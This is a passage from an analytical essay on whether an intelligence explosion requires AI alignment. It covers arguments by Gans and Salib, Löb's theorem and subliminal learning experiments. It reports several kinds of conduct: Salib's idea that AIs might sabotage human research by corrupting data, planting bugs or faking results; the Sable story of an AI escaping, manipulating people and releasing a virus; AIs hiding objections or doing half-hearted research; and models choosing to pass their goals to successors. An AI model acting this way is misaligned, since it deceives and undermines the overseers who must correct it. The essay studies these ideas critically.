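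Speed could also change the doctor's values. At 100 times human speed, a ten-second pause in a conversation would feel like 17 minutes. The emulation would probably spend most of its time with other emulations, and after one calendar year it would have lived for a century. Chalmers notes that even an unchanged basic value can have new effects. For example, the human wish for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than biological people do.

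Present hardware would limit this drift, but also the superhuman ability. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and could run at no more than about five times human speed. The computer has to update the neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, which gives it 20 microseconds per update at five times human speed. The arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds, so the computer couldn't reach ten times human speed, where it would have only 10. These are rough estimates for particular chips, and better hardware could raise the limit. Hanson imagined emulations running 260 times faster than people, but on nanomechanical computers that nobody has built.

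Copying can change a population's values even if no individual's values change. Suppose there are 1,000 emulations and only one wants copies of itself. If that one and its copies double in number every month, there will be 1,024 after ten months, outnumbering the other 999. Hanson argues that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. He expects most of the resulting emulations to value life even when it is hard or short. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though they might also help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

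These are good reasons not to trust an emulation just because the original person was nice, but they don't show that friendly emulations are impossible. The doctor's operators could limit the number of copies and restart the doctor from the same scan every week, before speed or power had much effect. Restarting would also keep the doctor from learning enough to become superintelligent, so it wouldn't produce a friendly superintelligence. But anyone who says that emulations could cause a singularity in a world where friendly AI is impossible has to claim that no person's decency could survive the process under any arrangement, and these arguments don't support a claim that strong.

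### If superhuman AI cannot exist

If superhuman AI is impossible in principle, perhaps because human thought depends on something no machine can have, then friendly superhuman AI and an intelligence explosion among machines are impossible too. But Vinge's sense of "singularity" requires only greater-than-human intelligence, which doesn't have to be artificial. Brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement could still produce it. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than AI, because the human brain already has evolved solutions to the hardest problems.

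In 1993 Vinge described an early form of intelligence amplification, judging that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. Vinge also proposed linking computers directly to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. Adding a fast new channel to an adult brain would be far harder, so Vinge suggested letting the connection develop with an embryo's brain, beginning with animals.

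Chalmers agrees that enhancement could lead to further enhancement, since an enhanced person might discover methods that nobody else could. He lists genes, drugs, surgery and even education as possible means. But he counts anyone whose thinking relies partly on non-biological components, such as a brain implant, as an artificial system. By that definition, a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant is a superhuman AI, and could be a friendly one if they are decent. Only purely biological enhancement would then clearly not involve AI. If AI must instead be a mind that runs entirely on a machine, brain-computer interfaces are also a possible route without AI.

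How far either could go is doubtful. Chalmers expects biology to limit the speed of thought, and the brain's structure may limit what it can understand. He therefore sees enhancement as at best the first stage of an explosion, after which people would replace the biological brain or design something new. If superhuman AI is impossible, people can't take that next step.

Genetic enhancement is also slow, because each improvement takes a generation. If each generation takes 25 years to grow up and is 10 per cent more able than the last, people will be only about 46 per cent more able after a century. Interfaces could improve faster, but the brain would still limit progress, because they can't speed up the thinking that only the brain can do. Drugs or surgery that worked on adults might avoid the wait for a new generation, though nobody knows whether they could raise intelligence far beyond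 today's best.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path, but was disappointed. A reviewer pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and evolution has made people treat competition as deadly. Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one based on "fang and talon". A singularity without AI could therefore still be bad for most people, but it would probably take generations by the biological routes.

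## Whether an AI would build successors it cannot align

A machine that can build a more capable machine may decide not to. Chalmers included this possibility among his motivational defeaters in 2010. He suggested that people might design AI+ systems to be disinclined to create successors, or that the systems might be intelligent enough to see that successors were against their interests. He didn't develop the point, but it leads to the best argument that a singularity depends on alignment. If aligning a more capable mind is hard for any builder, including an AI, then an AI that understood this would have the same reasons to fear its successor that people have to fear AI.

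The short forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose alignment is hard, so the first capable AI has goals its makers didn't intend. Becoming more capable would help it achieve those goals, but it stays as it is because it can't rule out that the improved version would have different ones. A fast intelligence explosion driven by a misaligned AI would therefore require an AI that could solve alignment even though people had failed to align it.

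### Gans's paperclip-maker

Gans sets the problem in what economists call a jungle economy, where nobody has property rights. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and each can take whatever weaker people hold. Someone then switches on an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It starts with no resources and a strength of 0, but it can invest in becoming stronger, and each gain in strength lets it take more resources.

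How far the AI goes depends on how many resources it must use to gain strength. To illustrate with figures that aren't Gans's, suppose people hold equal shares of the world's resources, which total 1, and reaching strength s uses up s²/4. The AI's net gain is s − s²/4, which keeps rising up to s = 1, so the AI overpowers everyone, spends a quarter of the world's resources doing so, and turns the rest into paperclips. If reaching strength s used up s² instead, the net gain would peak at s = ½, and the AI would rob only the weaker half of humanity.

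Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI gets stronger:

- A1: An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. Gans defends this by appeal to specialisation, since a machine built for one task should get further with it than a machine that also has paperclips to make.
- A2: Becoming more powerful requires capabilities for accumulating power.

The paperclip-maker therefore has to switch on a separate AI whose goal is power, and all three of Gans's conditions for a control problem hold. The two AIs have different interests, the new one will be stronger, and it wants more than the paperclip-maker has. It will use everything it can get, including the paperclip-maker's stock, to become more powerful, and return nothing. So the paperclip-maker ends up with no paperclips if it switches the new AI on, and with at least a few if it doesn't. Gans's Proposition 3 generalises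 this to show that, under A1 and A2, no AI will activate a power-accumulating AI unless it is already one itself.

Gans doubts that the paperclip-maker could solve the problem by giving its specialist a more modest goal, such as seizing some resources, handing them over and stopping. The specialist could never be sure that it had finished, and it couldn't turn itself back on once switched off. So it would stay on in case someone needed it, and keep gathering power in case it needed more.

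The result doesn't apply to AIs that specialise in research. Such an AI gains no power of its own in the model, so the paperclip-maker can safely switch it on and withhold resources if it misbehaves. If research includes research on AI, a chain of ever better researchers would be an intelligence explosion, and Proposition 3 doesn't rule that out. The model only prevents AIs from seizing what people own. Gans concludes that they would have to get their resources by voluntary trade, which can't leave people worse off. That is hard to accept of a superintelligence, since a machine far better than people at research would presumably also be good at finding ways to take things.

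Gans also identifies the weak point in A1, which treats improvement as the creation of a separate machine. An AI that could improve itself and stay committed to its original goal would face no threat from a specialist, so the paperclip catastrophe would again be a risk. Gans says the paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible.

### Salib's six orders

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wanted an argument that did without Gans's assumptions. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard case for fearing AI and applies it to the AI's own position. The case rests on the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. The first two apply to a powerful AI no matter who built it. (Salib adds that an AI needn't literally feel fear. It only has to act as a fearful agent would.)

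Salib argues that an AI couldn't align a successor just by giving it a copy of its own objective function, the formula used to score its behaviour in training. The difficulty of alignment needs this further defence because having such a function to copy seems to give an AI an advantage over people, who can't write down exactly what they want. But if the function counts only the paperclips an AI makes itself, a successor with the same function would compete with it for steel.

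An AI and its successor can disagree even if they share the same reward function and each gets credit for the other's paperclips. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI may come to value whatever behaviour got the reward. An AI that earned its scores by bending wire may end up caring about bending. Its successor may find that casting paperclips is faster and end up caring about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard the result as a disaster.

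An AI can learn a different goal from the one its developers meant to teach it, which researchers call goal misgeneralization and have observed in practice. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was always a good idea. When the developers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI trying to pass on its real goals to a successor would first have to find them among billions of parameters that nobody can yet read, which is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI.

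According to Salib, an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning what it builds.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align successors | Moderate |
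| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Refuses to start until it can align successors | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Starts as soon as it knows how | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Starts as soon as it knows how | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Starts as soon as it knows how | High |

The last three rows differ in danger, but the AI does the same thing in all of them because it can align successors before it can build any, and so never has a reason to hold back. An AI that could improve itself refuses to do so only in the two orders where the ability to align successors comes last.

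Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for AIs to become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because easy problems usually get solved before hard ones. To see the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. Deliberate self-improvement also requires expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned successor is only one of the many capable successors an AI could build, so an AI searching for one should find many unsafe improvements along the way. Human abilities fit this order, since nearly everyone can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could already explain why one AI might fear another.

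Salib therefore predicts that when AI reaches roughly the level of an average human, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People and machines would then face the same unsolved problem with about the same ability, and people might solve it first.

He also argues that the world would be fairly safe even if he had the order wrong. If alignment came before self-improvement, it would have to be the easier problem, and people, who can already improve AI, should solve it soon. This argument works only if alignment is as easy for people as it is for AI. An AI might find it easy to preserve the goals it already has while people still struggled to give it theirs.

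### The kind of alignment the argument needs

On this argument, a singularity depends on whether an AI can align its successor with its own goals, which could be possible even if friendly AI were not. Those goals don't have to be good for people. Once the paperclip-maker can guarantee that its successor will make paperclips, it has no reason to delay building that successor.

Conversely, friendly AI could be possible without a singularity following. Suppose people train a friendly AI, partly by luck, but no AI can pass its goals on to a more capable one. It would then refuse to build a successor, since the successor might harm the people the friendly AI cares about, and this refusal would prevent a singularity.

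If friendly AI is impossible only because nobody can say what is good for humanity, AIs with simple goals might still build successors. But simple goals may not be easier to pass on. If the hard part is getting a new mind to adopt any goal reliably, an AI with one goal would face much the same task as an AI with a thousand.

### When the gamble is worth taking

An AI with a reason to hold back may have a stronger reason to go ahead. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI values staying as it is at 10, a faithful successor (one that keeps its goals) at 100, and an unfaithful one at 0. If the chance of a faithful successor is p, building one is worth 100p on average, so the AI should gamble whenever p is above 10 per cent. Writing S for the value of staying, F for a faithful successor and U for an unfaithful one, the AI should gamble when

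p > (S − U) / (F − U)

The threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change.

| The AI's situation | S | F | U | It gambles if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens it | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| People will soon replace it | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| An unfaithful successor would do great harm by its standards | 10 | 100 | −100 | 55% |
| People will soon replace it, and an unfaithful successor would do great harm | 1 | 100 | −100 | 50.5% |
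| People will soon replace it with something as harmful as an unfaithful successor | −100 | 100 | −100 | 0% |

An AI that is about to be replaced becomes reckless if the worst outcome it risks is ending up with nothing, but the coming replacement hardly affects its choice if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. If people are about to cause that catastrophe anyway, any chance of avoiding it is worth taking.

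If an AI that values only paperclips builds a successor that betrays it, the worst outcome by its standards is that no paperclips get made. An AI that cares about people risks an outcome much worse than getting nothing it values, because an unfaithful successor might torture or kill them. The risk of betrayal may therefore deter friendly AIs from building successors more than it deters unfriendly ones.

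Salib's AI could also work on alignment first. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of building a faithful successor today and would have a 90 per cent chance after ten years of research. Ignoring whatever it produces in the meantime, it does better to wait. But if people have a 10 per cent chance of replacing it each year, it has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting the ten years. Waiting then gives it about a 31 per cent chance of building a faithful successor, which is worse than building today. Salib expects companies to stop running obsolete models. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them to build successors sooner.

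A successor may also keep some of the AI's goals and lose others. If the AI would achieve 10 by its own standards without a successor, and even a poorly aligned successor would achieve 15 by those standards, the AI does better by building one, however likely alignment is to fail.

### Safer ways to improve

An AI may have a better chance of aligning its successor than we have of aligning an AI. People who try to align an AI are working with a mind unlike their own, and they have no machine that already contains human values to start from. An AI could start with a copy of itself, which would already have its values, then change one thing, test the copy at length and delete it if the results looked wrong.

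Salib answers that access to a mind is different from understanding it. Developers can also read every parameter of a model and run as many copies as they like, yet they can't say what its goals are. Backups don't remove the danger either, since a successor with new goals would resist a return to the old version in order to keep them. This is a good reply for large jumps in ability. Conitzer compares asking people to judge the decisions of a vastly more capable AI to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. An AI would be in the dog's position if its successor were that far ahead of it. An AI might be able to judge a version of itself that was 2 per cent better, though small errors could add up over many such steps.

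The AI might also improve without changing its goals. It could run on faster chips, copy itself, collect more data or build narrow tools.

Salib argues that if an AI wants to maximise the metal *it* bends, copying itself would create a competitor, since the copy would want to do the bending. He expects such self-centred goals to be the norm, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways none of their members intended, as governments and companies do. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but thinks a big enough gain in speed might still change an AI's priorities. An AI that had to build its own chip factory would also probably attract attention.

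These replies show that copying itself and running faster are risky for an AI, but not that they are as risky as training a new mind. An AI could give its copies a single task and delete them when they finished. It also doesn't need its own chip factory while companies are buying chips for it.

Safe improvements can also shorten the pause. If solving alignment would take one AI a thousand years, a hundred copies running at ten times the speed could do it in one year if the work divided perfectly. The work wouldn't divide perfectly, but even a very imperfect division would make the plateau temporary. Salib partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people could push AI past the human level by running millions of human-level copies and letting them coordinate freely.

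*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hopeful version of the same process, in which developers first create AIs that match trustworthy and competent people, then direct them to solve the remaining problems of aligning far more capable systems. If that worked, the successors would have human values. An unfriendly AI with the same skills could use them to build successors that keep its own goals.

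### AIs that don't care

Suppose that a hundred AIs could each build a more capable successor. If ninety-nine refuse because they can't be sure of its goals, the next generation will come from the hundredth, which either doesn't care what its successor wants or wrongly believes that it has solved the problem. The hundredth AI could be an extreme case like Chalmers's singularity bomb, which wants to create more intelligent systems, but it would only need to be careless.

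The usual argument that AIs will care about keeping their goals is that if an AI wants U and lets itself become something that wants V, its future actions will be good for V and probably bad for U. The change is therefore a mistake by the standards the AI has when it decides. This argument is sound for an agent with settled, long-term aims for the world, but it leaves open which AIs have such aims. When a company asks an AI agent to make a piece of code run faster, the agent will usually test the code, rearrange it and report the result. It won't ask whether the code will help to train a rival, because its job ends that day and nothing a successor does a year later can affect whether it succeeded.

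Salib replies that tools of this kind fall outside his argument. He is answering the classic prediction that goal-seeking AIs will improve themselves to further their goals, and an AI with no model of its own goals isn't making that choice. He calls developing such systems for AI research "a serious danger". His reply is a fair answer to the classic prediction, but it concedes the claim that matters for a singularity. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to build a more capable one, whether or not the builders understand the risk or even have goals.

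### Rivals and human builders

AIs that care about aligning their successors could still pressure one another into building ones they cannot align. If each expects the others to build successors, each may prefer to build one first, much as human companies do. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate better than people, because they could show one another their code to prove their intentions, or reason that an exact copy will decide as they do. There might also be very few of them at first, and the first AI capable of self-improvement would have no others to coordinate with.

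If AIs could reliably learn each other's goals by reading one another's code, as proposed, they could probably read their successors' goals too, and would have much less reason to refrain from building them. Salib admits in a footnote that an AI may find another's code hard to understand, and AIs that couldn't reliably read each other's goals would have to take one another's promises on trust. Coordination between copies avoids this problem, but companies train different models, and the agreement would have to cover all of them.

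The argument would also have to cover people, since a human developer who wants a more capable AI doesn't need the present one to want it too. Salib accepts that people could "squander this opportunity" by building superhuman AI themselves. He then wonders whether the AIs might stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or fabricating results that lead researchers into dead ends. He says this could save humanity from itself.

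If an AI refused to build successors it could not align, its refusal would probably not hold back AI development for long. Developers try to find out why a training run fails, and they can go back to an older model or retrain the current one. They also choose which systems to keep. If one model does AI research well and another holds back, the company will use the first to build the next generation. Repeated often enough, this selects for AIs that don't mind building successors, or that hide their objections well. To keep blocking development, a cautious AI would need to be able to deceive its developers for years, and that ability would be a more serious problem for them than its caution.

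### Sable's three-year wait

Although Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, they largely accept Salib's argument in the story at the centre of their 2025 book. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts how an AI called Sable escapes from Galvanic, the company that made it. Sable tries to improve itself and finds that it has its own alignment problem. More training would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without losing them.

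So the AI in the story waits, and meanwhile it makes money, manipulates people, sabotages rival AI projects and releases a virus that leaves humanity dependent on the AI. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it makes a breakthrough in understanding its own workings. It can then write a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and the intelligence explosion begins. The story includes Salib's plateau and the sabotage that he thought might protect people, but the AI uses the plateau to disable them.

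Sable also avoids the problem in the way Gans thought safe. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, quotes a passage in which Sable builds versions of itself that are smarter in one domain but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". One that specialises in biomedicine designs the virus. In Gans's model, it would be a research AI with no power of its own, yet it gives Sable power over the whole world.

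The wait was partly a storytelling choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They consider it entirely plausible that if Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, this would easily have led to superintelligence. They evidently think a capable AI would have reason to delay, but they don't rely on it doing so, and in the story the delay doesn't save anyone.

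### The predicted plateau and the record

Salib made his prediction in May 2024, when he judged that GPT-4 could explain the danger of self-improvement but wasn't yet very good at machine learning research. Models have since become much better at that research, and no plateau has appeared. METR thinks AI is a large part of why Anthropic's progress has sped up.

Conitzer's trial bears more directly on whether an AI would be willing to build a successor. When he asked the AI to improve the small language model it had just trained for him, it became, in his word, "excited", and tried and evaluated all kinds of changes. We might have expected the sort of AI Salib describes to hesitate.

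But the test gave even a very cautious AI no reason to refuse, because the small model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and could never have threatened it. The work inside the companies is better evidence, because the models there help to build systems that will outperform and replace them. Those companies don't seem to be planning for the models to be reluctant. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a forecast that Claude will discover "compute multipliers" (ways of getting more out of the same computing power) "entirely by itself".

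Salib's prediction arguably hasn't been tested yet. It concerns AIs that match an average person at every cognitive task, and it applies only to the extent that those AIs have a say. At present people choose the goals, pay for the chips and decide when to train the next model. Conitzer describes a working group on recursive self-improvement that had trouble agreeing whether the term covers a process in which AI speeds up the work but people still perform some of the steps. Under Salib's stricter use of the term, today's systems aren't improving themselves, so they haven't had the chance to refuse.

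But the record does weaken his inference that an AI able to understand the risk will act on it. Today's models can explain why a more capable AI might not share its maker's goals, yet they help to build more capable AIs. They may have no lasting goals that a successor could work against. Or their main goal may be to do what their developers ask, in which case helping with the next model serves that goal rather than threatening it. Some model may also have objections and conceal them. Developers would have trouble detecting this, because half-hearted research would look much like a lack of skill.

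## Whether an AI can keep its goals as it improves

Salib's prediction that AIs will hold back depends on the premise that aligning a more capable successor would be about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people. If the AI's task is much easier, it has little to fear from its successors, and an unfriendly AI could keep improving itself even if nobody could ever make a friendly one.

### Trusting a mind one can't predict

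The programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, but they expect it to win because they know it is good at searching for winning moves. Similarly, an AI that builds a more intelligent successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's design. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, count this among the problems of making an intelligence explosion safe. The first AI's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

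*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating to another machine is so demanding for an AI. An AI that lets another machine perform one action has to approve a single judgement, but an AI that delegates in general has to approve every judgement the other machine might ever make. An AI faces the same demand when it rewrites its own code, because it will want to know that whatever it proves after the change will be true.

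In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an AI could use mathematical proof to assure itself that its successors would keep its goals. They looked for "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Take an AI that acts only on proof. It has a goal G and a system T of axioms and rules, and it performs an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs much faster. It would like to reason as follows:

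1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The AI can't prove step 2. Write □P for "T proves P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed, for any system that includes ordinary arithmetic, that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. The statement 0 = 1 shows why this is plausible. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", then, because it can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, it could prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel had already shown only an inconsistent system can give.

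Because of Löb's theorem, the AI can trust its successor to perform an action only if the AI itself has proved that the action achieves G. It would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which it can't do if the successor is more intelligent.

The AI could instead give its successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T, and an AI ten such steps above T can start a line of ten successors. But each successor can prove less than its builder, and the last one, which uses T, has no weaker system in the series to pass on. The loss might hardly matter in practice for a few generations, but the process can't continue indefinitely.

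### Ways round the obstacle

Löb's theorem blocks this simple form of trust, but not every form. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment is well behaved, and describes one type of environment that qualifies. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) says that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and offers two logics that stay consistent.

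Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its later beliefs. If it discovers that it will one day be very confident of a statement, it becomes confident now, even without a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the reasoner concludes only that its later self is probably right.

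Knowing that each successor will probably keep its predecessor's goals gives less assurance over many generations. If each generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping them, the chance that a thousand generations all do is only 37 per cent. The later self in Garrabrant's result is also the same method with more time to compute, whereas a successor may have a new design. It could share the original AI's beliefs without sharing its goals.

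Decision theorists have worked more directly on whether an AI would keep its goals. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about an agent that chooses in advance a policy for every situation it might meet. Under the theorem's conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to change itself into a different agent. One condition is that it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real AI does, and a cleverer successor could not improve the reasoning of one that did. The paper tries to replace this condition with a weaker one about how the agent learns. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with this research, says the work is still far from yielding advice that isn't obvious.

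Perhaps AIs won't use proofs anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning. It adds that proofs about the outside world start from assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change is beneficial before making it, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that today's self-improving systems rely on benchmarks and statistical estimates instead.

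An AI that relies on tests won't get stuck for lack of a proof, but its goals can drift. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. It uses an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A strict check could still reject every bad update, but it would also reject some good ones.

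Their result about repeated updates is more worrying. They construct a series in which every update raises the score on a limited test and lowers the true score. If each update gains one point on what the test covers and loses two on what it leaves out, then after ten updates the test score is up by ten and the true score is down by ten. An AI that tested its successors' loyalty could lose its goals this way while the test results kept improving.

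### Alexander's theorem

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that a machine can be completely sure only of machines less intelligent than itself. The agents in the argument sit in an empty room and state mathematical truths forever. Alexander measures their intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². A program can stand for an ordinal by printing programs that stand for smaller ones, and programs for larger ordinals take more ingenuity to write. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a program.

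One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other claims to know is true. Suppose B knows programs for all the finite numbers and nothing larger, so its level is ω. If A totally endorses B, A can write a program that runs B and prints every program B recognises. A knows that this new program stands for an ordinal above all of B's, in this case ω itself, so A's level is at least ω + 1. The same method works whatever B knows, so A always has the higher level of intelligence.

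Alexander says a designer presumably knows its creation's code and makes sure that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods. If so, no machine can design one that is more intelligent by Alexander's measure. Even readers who reject that measure have to accept that there is no endless sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

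The assumptions make this a much weaker argument against an intelligence explosion. The measure ignores speed, engineering skill and knowledge of the world, so an AI could do a century of research in a week and still rank below its maker. The second result rules out only endless sequences, and an explosion might need no more than a hundred generations. The premise about truthfulness is also doubtful, because people who train a model have its code but don't know that it is right about everything. The theorem doesn't apply to a builder who is only very confident of that.

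Alexander allows another exception, in which two machines each write half of a successor and keep it secret from the other. A successor could also learn from the world after its creation. Alexander replies that somebody could tell the builder what the successor had observed, but the comparison would then be with a better-informed builder than the one that made the successor.

A builder that knows its successor's code can be certain that the successor never errs or make it more intelligent by Alexander's measure, but not both. This trade-off applies to people who build AI as well as to an AI that builds another. The theorem is about true beliefs, and a successor that believed only truths could still have different goals from its builder. Löb's obstacle applies whether G stands for human welfare or for paperclips.

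### Traits that pass between models

Researchers can also measure what passes from one AI model to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another by training on data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and trained a "student" model on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the same one.

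Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and 10,000 lists of numbers. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent when it was trained and tested with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that introduces it as Qwen. With a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

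Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed only if teacher and student came from the same base model, the network developers start from when they train a model further. It didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. They argue that if two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other on any material moves its parameters towards the other's, so it acquires the trait too.

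Later work supports a weaker version of this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training on numbers generated by an OLMo model that loved tigers, a Qwen model chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more widely, with smaller models and many training settings, and found transfer between different models, though it was usually slight.

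| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, but not when they retrained all the parameters. Removing the default system prompt after training cut the wolf answers from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect by retraining all the parameters of a small model, so it is not just an artefact of LoRA.

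More complicated traits can pass too, at least in part. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used teachers and students with the same base model throughout:

- They trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2 per cent accuracy. A student that saw only its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.
- They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained on numbers, did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for male names.
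- They steered a third teacher to cheat at chess in every game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

In every case the tendency was weaker in the student than in its teacher. If each new generation kept 60 per cent of the previous generation's tendency, less than 8 per cent of the original strength would be left after five generations.

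The student also doesn't always acquire the same trait as its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits, and models that Nief and colleagues trained on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used only teachers that liked the animal or object being tested, so their results can't show whether a student has learned to like owls or is just more likely to think of them. The difference would matter a great deal to an AI that wanted its successor to protect owls.

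Nobody asked the teachers in these cases to pass anything on, and there is no sign that they tried to. An AI might still benefit from such unintended transfer if it trained a copy of itself, because the copy would have the same base model. It could expect much less help with a successor of a new design, which a large jump in ability may well require.

### Would a model pass on its goals deliberately?

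Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They trained versions of five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Each version of a model learned a different answer: its parameters, its current process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then presented a scenario in which the model had developed a much more capable successor and could decide how to configure it.

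In 96 per cent of cases, models without the extra training chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their goal chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 44 per cent of cases, and those that identified with their family or their preferences did so about as often. Models that identified with their parameters or their current process, which a successor can't inherit, did so in about 10 per cent of cases.

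The untrained models may have deferred partly because they were given that option. In another scenario, they had to decide whether a successor should keep their preferences or get different ones, and they could not leave the decision to the operator. They chose to have the successor keep their preferences 98 per cent of the time.

The models only answered multiple-choice questions about an imaginary event. Their answers suggest that some might choose to pass on their goals, but the experiment didn't test whether any could. In the leakage experiments, traits did pass from model to model, but nobody was trying to send them.

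### Are simple goals easier to keep?

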